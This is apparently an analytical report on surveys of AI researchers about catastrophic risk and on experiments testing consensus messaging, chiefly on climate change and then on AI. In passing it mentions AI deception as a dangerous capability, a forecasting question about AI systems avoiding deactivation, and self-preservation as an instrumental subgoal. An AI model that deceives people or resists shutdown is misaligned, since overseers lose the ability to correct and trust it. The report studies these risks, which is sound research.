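| Median | 10% | Typical AI researcher sees a one-in-ten risk |
| Mean | 18% | Researchers' average risk estimate is nearly one in five |
| Share who gave at least 10% | 51% | Half of researchers see at least a one-in-ten risk |
| Share who gave less than 10% | 49% | Nearly half of researchers put the risk below one in ten |
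| Share who gave less than 25% | 74% | Three in four researchers put the risk below 25% |

The press also reported the 2023 wave in different ways. TIME, like Wilson, reported that most respondents gave a probability of at least 5%. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median answer of a divided group as a shared view. It also left out disempowerment, which might not kill anyone.

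MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the public summary of the Delphi study, has an even more alarming first takeaway, that 18 of 24 AI risks carry at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Catastrophic outcomes include, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses that large. For each risk they knew about, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, and the 10% refers to the panel's mean. The highest mean was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

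Saeri and colleagues describe the 10% line as a reference level and say that small changes to their scale could move some risks across it. They also found that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe is. Adding up the 18 results would not show that some catastrophe is nearly certain, because the same events could cause several catastrophes.

### When powerful systems will arrive

AI Impacts asks researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecasts gave this a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in the latest wave. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the year was 2098. That is 56 years later than the latest date for tasks, even though occupations consist of tasks. AI Impacts says the reason for the gap is unclear, though the different definitions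 and wording may explain some of it.

FRI's panel also disagrees about the pace of progress. In Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary, the top quartile gave an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (a famous open question in mathematics) by 2040, while the bottom quartile gave 30%. The median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

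Wladawsky-Berger also reports that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario for 2030. FRI had instead asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario best matched reality. An expert could answer 23% and still think the scenario impossible. After a critic pointed this out in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, FRI corrected the wording of its report.

### Which policy is right

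AI Impacts asked researchers what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In the latest wave, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share choosing a much slower pace had grown from 5% to 9%.

A newer but much smaller poll found more support for caution. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Nearly half also expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of almost ten percentage points. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports a survey, which may be the same one, in which more than half favoured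 slowing or stopping.

The Delphi panel mostly agreed on who should act, assigning primary responsibility for most risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. But Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or which governments should adopt. MIT nonetheless writes in its public summary that "experts point to three implications", including enforceable rules and international coordination. The research team inferred these implications from the ratings, and a policymaker could easily mistake them for proposals the 272 experts endorsed.

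### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, FRI tested whether people who disagreed about AI risk would converge if they had enough time to argue. It recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned people. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting events. The concerned participants were specialists, whom FRI found through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

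Participants estimated how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Disagreement about the near future explains little of the gap either. Participants looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best questions was whether the testers now known as METR would find that AI systems could operate on their own and avoid deactivation. FRI calculated that the answer would close about 5% of the gap on average.

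The groups disagreed more about the longer term, including how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

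The two groups were much closer on whether AI would do severe damage within a thousand years, which could mean extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics gave this a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. Many sceptics also found their own estimates of existential catastrophe worryingly high, and one argued that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity justified the same policy as a 25% chance. People who will never agree on a probability may therefore still support the same law. The project had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it cannot show how more typical experts would respond to such a debate.

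### Disputes over whom to count

Specialists and superforecasters give such different answers that the choice of experts can determine the result. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) cites a study in which the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Saeri and colleagues concede that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, and may be less well calibrated. They chose specialists because distinguishing between 24 technical risks takes knowledge that general forecasters lack.

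Superforecasters' skill at short-term questions may not carry over to unprecedented events, but specialists don't have a better record on AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and experts underestimated it even more. Experts expected it to be years before AI could do tasks such as writing a school history essay, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do them within months. This suggests that surveys give dates that are too late. It is weaker evidence about extinction risk, because someone can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right about how dangerous it is.

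People also disagree about whether publishing on machine learning makes someone an expert on its dangers. In Field's sample, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. People who knew the idea better were less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated. Field infers that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research. However, the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people who already worry have more reason to read that research. Field also randomly assigned participants one of four short readings, ranging from a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell to a news article that did not cover the subject. Opinions hardly changed, but reading a few pages is a poor test of the effect of deeper study.

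Low response rates are a more serious problem. Of the nearly 20,000 people invited to AI Impacts' latest wave, about 759 gave a probability of at least 10%. The true share would be about 4% if everyone who did not answer would have given a lower probability, and about 96% if they would all have given at least 10%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone cannot show where the true share lies between them.

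AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers responded to its 2023 survey at similar rates. This makes a badly skewed sample less likely, but worried people within each group may still have been more likely to respond. An audience that had chosen to attend a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean of 50.5% on a similar question before the event began. Field partly addressed this problem by reporting results separately for each profession. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement that the risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

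Critics of AI Impacts also point out that only some of its respondents saw any one version of the extinction question. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered two questions about such outcomes. The median answer was 5% for three of the four wordings and 10% for the fourth. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one odd phrase, but all four wordings went to the same self-selected group.

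Employers' interests could bias answers in either direction. A company researcher might play down a danger that invites regulation, or exaggerate it to make the company's products sound powerful. AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few researchers from frontier companies, which now publish less. That limits this bias but also leaves out people who have seen the newest systems. Saeri and colleagues say some of their panellists may work for organisations with a stake in AI policy. They kept individual answers anonymous and let nobody with such a conflict design or analyse the study. Anonymity removes the fear of an employer's reaction, but not the influence of years spent working with people who share an outlook.

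SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Palisade says its interviewees are not representative, because it found them through its own contacts and people with something to say were more willing to appear.

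### When agreement is evidence

Ten witnesses who saw an accident from ten different windows are better evidence than ten people who read the same newspaper report. A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that n experts estimate the same quantity, that their errors all have the same variance v, and that the errors of any two experts have correlation r. The variance of their average is then v(1 + (n−1)r)/n. The average of m independent experts would have variance v/m. Setting these equal gives

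m = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

so n correlated opinions are worth m independent ones. With 1,000 opinions and r = 0.1, m is 1,000 divided by 100.9, or about ten.

| Number of opinions | Worth if r = 0.01 | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

If the average correlation between experts' opinions is r, a group of any size is worth at most 1/r independent opinions. At r = 0.1 the limit is 10, so going from 1,000 signatures to 10,000 adds almost nothing. Twenty experts from unrelated backgrounds with r = 0.02 would be worth about 14 independent opinions, more than the thousand signatories.

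In this formula, r measures whether experts are wrong in the same direction, not how often they agree. A thousand chemists agree on the boiling point of water because they have good evidence, so their agreement isn't suspect. For human extinction, r is very hard to estimate because nobody can check the errors. The formula also treats opinions as numerical estimates of equal quality, so it is only a rough guide to interpreting signatures on a letter.

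The formula is still useful for judging the 2026 request by more than 1,000 AI company employees for a slowdown option. Many of them work for the same few companies, have similar training, read the same papers and talk to one another, so one influential but wrong argument may have misled hundreds of them. The sceptics in those companies have the same problem, so this is no reason to side with them. But colleagues who have all seen the same alarming internal test may know something that outsiders don't. They might count as only a few independent witnesses, yet their testimony could be better evidence than thousands of guesses from outside. A policymaker can also check whether people with different employers and training reached the same conclusion.

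Agreement in surveys also calls for caution, because experts' answers may not be independent. In FRI's 2023 project, whether a participant's peers would change their minds was among the most informative questions for both groups, which suggests that experts rely on one another's judgement. Delphi studies ask experts to consider one another's answers, so agreement in the final round is less independent than agreement in the first. Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for experts' mean estimate of the probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities. This interval shows how much the mean might vary with another sample of similar experts, but it does not account for a mistake that most such experts share.

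### Separating disbelief from ignorance

Lohn, who works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability hides how much an expert knows. In his example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so your "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. If you judge only by the sides you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

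Lohn proposes asking experts how certain they are that a catastrophe will occur (C) and that it will not (N), and counting the remainder, 1 − C − N, as ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is C/(C + N). An expert who says 25% could mean [C, N, I] = [0.25, 0.75, 0] if they think they have complete knowledge, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] if they think they have almost none.

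FRI's sceptics initially put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, and its concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, if the sceptics' numbers were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. In that case, they would have disagreed only about the strength of the evidence against catastrophe. FRI did not ask the questions that would settle this, but Lohn thinks the groups' Beliefs probably did differ, given the arguments they made.

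He also compares ways of combining experts' judgments. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. Their combined Belief could be 3% or 32%, depending on the method and on what the remaining 85% and 80% represent. If the remainder is ignorance, neither expert has evidence against catastrophe, and their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.32. If it is certainty that no catastrophe will occur, the experts contradict each other with a weight of 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2, or 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the contradictory part and rescales what remains, which gives a Belief of 0.042. Yager's rule counts the contradiction as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.03 but a Plausibility of 0.32.

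Both rules assume that each expert brings new evidence. For experts who have read the same papers, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works roughly like an average. In his example, Beliefs of 0.045 and 0.06 from two experts combine to 0.078 under Dempster's rule but 0.052 under pooling. If an analyst used Dempster's rule to combine the Beliefs of hundreds of colleagues with the same sources, she would count the same evidence hundreds of times.

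Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side. He accepts that the combination rules can give paradoxical results and that none is always best. Experts may also be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities, since they have had less practice at it.

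## Experiments that tell the public what scientists agree on

Expert agreement helps a campaign only if telling people about it changes their minds. Researchers have tested this mostly with climate change. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 97% to 99.9% of the scientific literature agrees that humans are changing the climate, but that recent surveys in six European countries found average public estimates of only 65% to 71%. A message can correct that underestimate. Campaigners on AI risk have no comparable figure, because AI experts agree widely only on modest claims.

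### From a percentage to a policy

The gateway belief model describes how closing the gap might raise support for policy. In the version in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015), someone reads that 97% of climate scientists agree and raises her estimate of how many do. She takes agreement among experts as a sign that they are right, so she becomes more confident that the climate is changing and that humans are the cause, and she worries more. These changes make her want more action. Since the message doesn't mention policy, its effect should shrink with each step.

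Suppose a message raises perceived consensus by 15 points on a 100-point scale. If belief rises by 0.2 points for each point of perceived consensus, the message raises belief by 15 × 0.2 = 3 points. If support for a policy rises by 0.3 points for each point of belief, support rises by 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 points. Statisticians call belief a mediator and the 0.9 points an indirect effect. With several mediators, such as belief and worry, they multiply the effects along each route and add the results.

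The same calculation with the original study's coefficients gives an even smaller number. The messages raised perceived consensus by 12.8 points, which would raise support by about half a point out of 100 through belief and worry combined.

Detecting effects this small takes a large experiment. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment needs about 28 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance, and about 7,700 in each group for a 0.9-point difference. A small experiment that finds no effect on policy support therefore doesn't refute the model.

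Researchers randomly choose who reads the message, so any later difference between the groups beyond chance is an effect of the message. But they can't randomly assign beliefs. The 0.2 and the 0.3 would come from observing that people who raised one answer also tended to raise the next. Participants who want to please the researchers might raise all their answers, even if none of those beliefs influenced the others. To test the later steps, researchers would have to change belief or worry without changing perceived consensus. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019) concede in *The gateway belief model* that this would take separate experiments.

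### Large effects on perceived consensus, small ones on policy

In the original study, 1,104 Americans answered the same questions about climate change twice. In between, most saw one of ten versions of the 97% message, some of which used pie charts or metaphors, while a control group read unrelated news. Van der Linden and colleagues concluded that the messages raised people's estimates of how many scientists agree, that this strengthened their belief in climate change and their worry about it, and that these increased support for action.

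Kahan (2017), in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, reanalysed the data and found that the published before-and-after averages for belief, worry and support combined the two groups. When he separated them, their final answers differed by 1.3 points on belief that climate change is happening and by 2.5 points on both worry and support, all on 100-point scales. Differences this small could easily have arisen by chance.

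In *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach reply that Kahan should have compared how much each person changed, which is a more sensitive test. By that measure, the messages significantly increased worry and belief that humans are the cause, but the result for support depended on which statistical test they used. They blame the unclear results on a control group of only 115 people, and argue, correctly, that an indirect effect can exist even when the total effect is too small to detect. But without a detectable total effect, the evidence that the messages raised support comes from steps in the indirect path that nobody randomised.

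Van der Linden and colleagues got a clearer result from a much larger experiment with 6,301 Americans, recruited with quotas for age, education, ideology and other traits. They divided participants evenly between a group that received the 97% message and a control group that did a word-sorting task. Perceived consensus rose by 16.8 points in the message group and 0.6 in the control group. Support for action, on a seven-point scale, rose by 0.11 with the message and 0.03 without it. Both differences between the groups were statistically significant.

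Većkalov and colleagues tested the 97% message on 10,527 people in 27 countries in 2023. They recruited mostly through social media and mailing lists, so participants were unusually young and educated. One group read only the 97% message, another also read that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis, and the control group read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing twice a day.

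The table compares the effects of the 97% message in the two experiments. The measure is Cohen's d, the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation of the answers.

| Outcome | US replication | 27 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans are the cause | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 |
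| Support for action | 0.09 | 0.02 |

If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.47 means that the average person who read the message gave a higher answer than about 68% of the control group. For a d of 0.02, the figure is about 51%, barely above the 50% expected if the message had no effect.

The two results for support differ less than they seem to. The confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.08 in the 27-country test and from 0.04 to 0.14 in the US replication, so both are compatible with a very small positive effect. Participants in the 27-country test also had less to learn from the message, because their average estimate of the consensus was already about 85% before they saw it.

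Earlier experiments also found that consensus messages change people's estimates of scientific agreement more than their own beliefs. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. It found an effect of 0.55 on perceived consensus and 0.12 on belief in the scientific facts, using a measure almost identical to d. Većkalov and colleagues cite another meta-analysis, which also included other kinds of climate messages and found no effect on support for public action. However, a preregistered replication in China, *The Gateway Belief Model* (2025), concluded that consensus messages can increase support. It also found that people who felt less affected by global warming were more likely to revise their estimates of scientific agreement.

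Van der Linden and colleagues argue that small effects matter when a message reaches millions of people. They equate an effect size (d) of 0.15 with a change in public support from 50% to 54%, and note that the Brexit referendum was closer than that. But they found an effect of 0.09 on support, and their participants already averaged 5.46 on a scale where 4 meant doing the same amount as now. Much of the increase may have come from people who already wanted more action.

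### When only two-thirds of scientists agree

Adding the sentence about a crisis raised participants' estimates of how many scientists agree on that point, but did not further increase worry or support. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that 88% agreement may be too low to convince people, but participants had also guessed that figure fairly accurately beforehand.

A campaigner with a weaker majority could leave the number out, but Myers, Maibach and colleagues (2015) found in *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* that Americans gave lower estimates of agreement after reading a statement without a number than after reading one with a number.

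A 2026 experiment tested a much smaller majority, the 65% of scientists who favoured expanding nuclear energy. Its participants were 1,634 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They guessed what percentage of a group supported expanding nuclear energy, saw the actual figure for at least five seconds, and guessed again. The group was scientists for some participants and supporters of their own party or the opposing party for others.

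Those who saw the figure for scientists raised their estimates by about nine points more than the other participants. But in the mediation analysis, people whose estimates rose more had less trust and interest in science and a less favourable view of nuclear energy. The experimenters suggest this is because people feel bad when they discover how wrong they were.

It could also be that these people disliked nuclear power all along. People who raise their estimates most tend to have started with low ones, and people who think few scientists support nuclear power may well dislike it themselves. The experimenters asked about attitudes only after the message, so they cannot rule this out. Here the lack of randomisation in the later steps may have made a harmless message look harmful.

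The experiment shows that people adjust their estimates when told about a 65% majority, but it provides no evidence that hearing about such a majority increases support. It also can't show whether 97% would have worked better, because nobody saw a higher figure for scientists and every participant saw some message. Kerr and Wilson (2018), in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, used a better design for that question. They randomly assigned people to read about high or low agreement on climate change or genetically modified food, or to read no message. For climate change, the two levels were 97% and 63%.

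When only a modest majority of scientists agree, telling people so also lowers some people's estimates of agreement. Someone who thought 80% of scientists supported nuclear power would learn that support was weaker. Likewise, someone who assumed that nearly all AI researchers see a serious risk of extinction might become less worried after learning how divided the researchers are.

### Repeated questions, irritation and party loyalty

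Asking the same question before and after a message can itself change the answer. Participants may guess what the researchers hope to find, or repeat the number they have just seen. In the original study, the most common estimate was 50% before the message and 97% afterward, when nearly a third of those who had read the message gave exactly that number. Answers can also rise without any message. In the US replication, worry rose by 0.28 points in the message group and by 0.18 in the control group. Većkalov and colleagues note that asking people to guess first makes the message more effective because it draws attention to their mistake. The message may therefore have less effect on newspaper readers, who don't usually write down a guess first.

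Researchers try to limit these problems by disguising the topic, adding unrelated questions, and comparing the message group with a control group that answers the same questions. Većkalov and colleagues also gave the control group a 97% figure, and asked about belief, worry and support only once. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* (2024), on vaccination, compared designs in which participants did or did not estimate the consensus before seeing the message. Perceived consensus rose by about ten points in both, so this effect does not depend on asking twice. However, the study found no causal evidence that perceived consensus affects support for vaccination.

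Another objection is that consensus messages may cause reactance, the irritation people feel when they think someone is trying to restrict their freedom to make up their own minds. *Climate change consensus messages cause reactance* (Chinn and Hart, 2023) found that these messages can provoke it. In the 27-country test, however, more people quit right after the sentence about dentists than right after the consensus message, which suggests that most readers didn't react that way. People who distrusted climate scientists also raised their estimates of scientific agreement more than people who trusted them. A few readers may still have become more hostile without this showing in the average, and someone can accept that 97% of scientists agree while resenting being told so.

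Kahan and others argue that people judge experts partly by whether the experts' conclusions fit the values of their own group. Under this theory, called cultural cognition, a consensus message should increase division, because people who dislike regulation will dismiss the scientists. Cook and Lewandowsky (2016) found that consensus information backfired among Americans who strongly favoured free markets. According to van der Linden and colleagues' reply to Kahan, a larger American study by Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) did not reproduce this result.

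Both sides cite Bolsen and Druckman (2018), who tested a consensus message on Americans in *Do partisanship and politicization undermine the impact of a scientific consensus message about climate change?* Kahan emphasises that the message did not affect support for climate policy and backfired among politically sophisticated Republicans, while van der Linden and colleagues point out that it raised perceived consensus in every partisan group. These findings are compatible, because a Republican can learn that scientists agree and still reject a carbon tax.

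In both the US replication and the 27-country test, people on the right raised their estimates more than people on the left, but they also started lower. Suppose a conservative moves from 61% to 73% and a liberal from 79% to 88%. The conservative has moved three points more but has closed only a third of the gap to 97%, while the liberal has closed half. Većkalov and colleagues likewise found that when people started from the same estimate, those on the left revised it more. So the message can bring the two sides closer even if conservatives give it less weight.

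In the nuclear-power experiment, the more conservative participants were, the less they raised their estimates of scientists' support. They may have trusted the scientists less, or already have guessed close to 65%. Dislike of the conclusion is an unlikely reason, since Republicans support nuclear power more than Democrats do. Participants who saw the figure for their own party lowered their estimates on average, but they may have been correcting them rather than resisting the message. Gallup had found that only 39% of Democrats favoured nuclear power. If the message gave a similar figure, a Democrat who had guessed 50% would have had to lower her estimate to be right.

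### When people also hear from the other side

Most of these experiments show people only the consensus message, but in public debate people also hear from experts who disagree. *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) found that even a modest amount of dissent among scientists reduced Americans' support for environmental policy. Disagreement may therefore affect policy support more directly than agreement does.

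In *Can journalistic "false balance" distort public perception of consensus in expert opinion?*, Koehler (2016) told participants exactly how many experts on a panel took each side of various issues. Participants who also read comments from one expert on each side perceived less agreement overall than those who saw only the counts, and were worse at telling the issues on which experts mostly agreed from those on which they were divided. They were also less likely to think experts agreed enough on the high-consensus issues to guide government policy. Two opposing quotations in a news story could therefore weaken a consensus message even if the story also gives the correct percentage.

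In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017), people saw the consensus message alongside a real petition that denies any such consensus, and the petition cancelled most of the message's effect. Warning people about such misinformation preserved up to two-thirds of the effect. In PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model*, van der Linden says later experiments found that misinformation about the consensus reduces support for action, though it is harder to predict which beliefs or emotions it changes in the process. The samples in those later experiments were not representative.

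This research applies only partly to AI. Giving both sides equal space misleads readers when nearly all experts agree, but AI researchers are divided over how serious the catastrophic risks are. A journalist who quotes one worried researcher and one sceptic is not badly misrepresenting the field. A campaigner could warn people about a fake petition, but it would be dishonest to treat real disagreement among researchers as misinformation.

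### Votes, salience and time

Most of these experiments measure answers within minutes of the message. Deryugina and Shurchkov (2016), in *The effect of information provision on public consensus about climate change*, contacted Americans again six months later. By then, Kahan reports, those who had read the message were no longer significantly more likely than before to think humans were causing climate change. Većkalov and colleagues cite studies that still detected effects on perceived consensus after days or weeks. Repeating the message might help the effects last, especially where people keep hearing the opposite, though Većkalov and colleagues expect each repetition to add less as people become familiar with the message.

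Telling people what experts agree on can have lasting effects. *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments* describes a large field study in the Czech Republic that told people how widely doctors trusted the COVID-19 vaccines. More of them then got vaccinated, and Bartoš and colleagues (2022) found in *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* that the increase lasted. But people can get vaccinated on their own, whereas passing a climate law requires a majority in parliament.

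The questions about support also involved no trade-offs. Participants said whether "people" or "society" should do more or less about climate change, but they did not have to accept a higher fuel price or choose between climate policy and a tax cut. Someone can move from 5 to 6 on such a scale and still vote based on the cost of housing. To measure salience, researchers would have to make participants rank issues or choose between candidates who differ on several of them. Even then, participants would not hear a party leader telling them to ignore the scientists, which is when attentive voters stop listening in Zaller's theory.

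Experiments also ensure that participants see the message, which a campaign cannot do. If a message raises support by 0.9 points among those who read it but only one adult in ten does, average support among all adults rises by 0.09 points.

For evidence from outside the laboratory, van der Linden and colleagues point to US surveys in which perceived consensus and belief in human-caused climate change have both risen since 2010. They blame organised efforts to spread doubt for slowing progress. But the surveys cannot show whether learning about the consensus changed people's beliefs, or whether people who came to accept climate change then assumed that scientists agreed with them. Researchers could test this with a field experiment, advertising the consensus in randomly chosen towns and comparing polls and votes there with those in other towns a year later. The Cambridge Social Decision-Making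 Lab's *Gateway Belief Model* page lists field experiments and studies that follow people over time among the work the group wants to do next.

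## Experiments with messages about AI and its risks

Experiments on messages about AI are fewer and newer than those on climate change. The experiment closest to the climate research tested a message about a consensus in favour of AI research, not a consensus about the dangers of AI. Most of the warnings researchers have tested are news stories, slogans or short essays.

### A consensus in favour of AI

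*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), by researchers at three US universities, reports two preregistered experiments based on the gateway belief model. Messages about scientific consensus raised people's estimates of how many scientists agree. Higher estimates were associated with more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope, which were in turn associated with more support for AI research and more willingness to raise awareness of it.

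The reported increase in support is an indirect effect, through hope. As in the climate experiments, the researchers randomised the message but not the later steps, so hope may not have caused the increase.

How the message worked also depended on how well people thought scientists could work together. It acted more through beliefs about AI among those who thought scientists worked together poorly, and more through hope among those who thought they worked together well.

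A warning might work quite differently. It would have to act through worry, and people who trust scientists to cooperate might conclude that scientists will solve the problem. AI researchers also agree far less about extinction. Finally, supporting research requires no sacrifice from respondents, whereas a limit on AI development could deprive them of products they like or reduce the returns on their pensions.

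### News stories that warn

In May 2024, researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans who resembled the population in age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. Some also read a mock news article of just over 400 words about either the benefits or the risks of AI for jobs, health care, public safety and education. The table shows each article's effects on seven-point scales, relative to reading only the definition.

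| Outcome | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have good effects on daily life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| The benefits outweigh the risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear effect | +0.21 |

The warning changed beliefs at least twice as much as the good news. But its effect on support for regulation was only about a quarter of its effect on beliefs about daily life, a drop similar to the one in the climate experiments. The warning also made people slightly less confident that science solves more problems than it creates. Scientists who warn about AI may therefore weaken faith in science a little, although the question was about what science achieves, not whether scientists are honest.

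The comparison with this experiment's control group has a flaw. The researchers ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group was not given an article. The control group ended up with 1,330 people, and the article groups with 829 and 877. If the groups started out equal, about a third of the people assigned to an article dropped out, and the more patient readers who remained may have differed from the control group from the start. The comparison between the two article groups is more reliable because they lost similar numbers of people.

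A much shorter warning had a much smaller effect. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* tested single sentences, including one that described AI as a source of social progress and another that warned it "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 59% among people who read the first sentence, 55% among those who read the second and 58% among those who read neither. The 2023 extinction statement is also a single sentence, though its famous signatories may give it more weight.

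Good news about AI can affect policy views too. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation. Few experiments show people good news and warnings together, although most people hear about AI that way.

### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

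Some critics argue that warnings about extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines shown to each group would differ in content but not in tone.

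The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. To rate capability, participants judged how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Because this wording combines two questions, the later experiments also measured likelihood and impact separately.

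The results on distraction are more mixed than the title implies. In the second experiment, people who had read existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses, the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, the same headlines raised the rating by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. The uncorrected p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.4, which includes a slight loss of concern but not one as large as in the second experiment.

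In the third experiment, all groups rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that institutions could become distracted even if individuals don't. A committee with time for one hearing, or a funder with a fixed budget, has to choose between deepfakes and extinction, while a reader can worry about both.

### Jobs, children and extinction compete

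*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The study tested three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

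Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. For jobs and children, messages that stated the risk plainly did better than those that appealed to consensus.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, measures relative preference. A simple version of a message's score is

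score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown

Each respondent answered 15 questions with four messages in each, so they saw each of the 18 messages about 3.3 times on average. A score of 0 means that people picked the message as best and as worst equally often.

Suppose four messages raised the share of people who sign a petition by 9, 8, 7 and 5 percentage points. Everyone might pick the last one as the worst, giving it a score of −1, even though it raised the share by 5 points. The ranking would be the same if the effects were a tenth as large, or if all four messages made people less likely to sign and the last did so most. Trippenbach and colleagues could have told these cases apart only with a group that saw no message and a count of who actually signed something.

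The small number of messages on each theme is another weakness. One of the three on mental health, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that the theme's average would have been zero without it. Extinction might have ranked quite differently if the study had used three other sentences about it.

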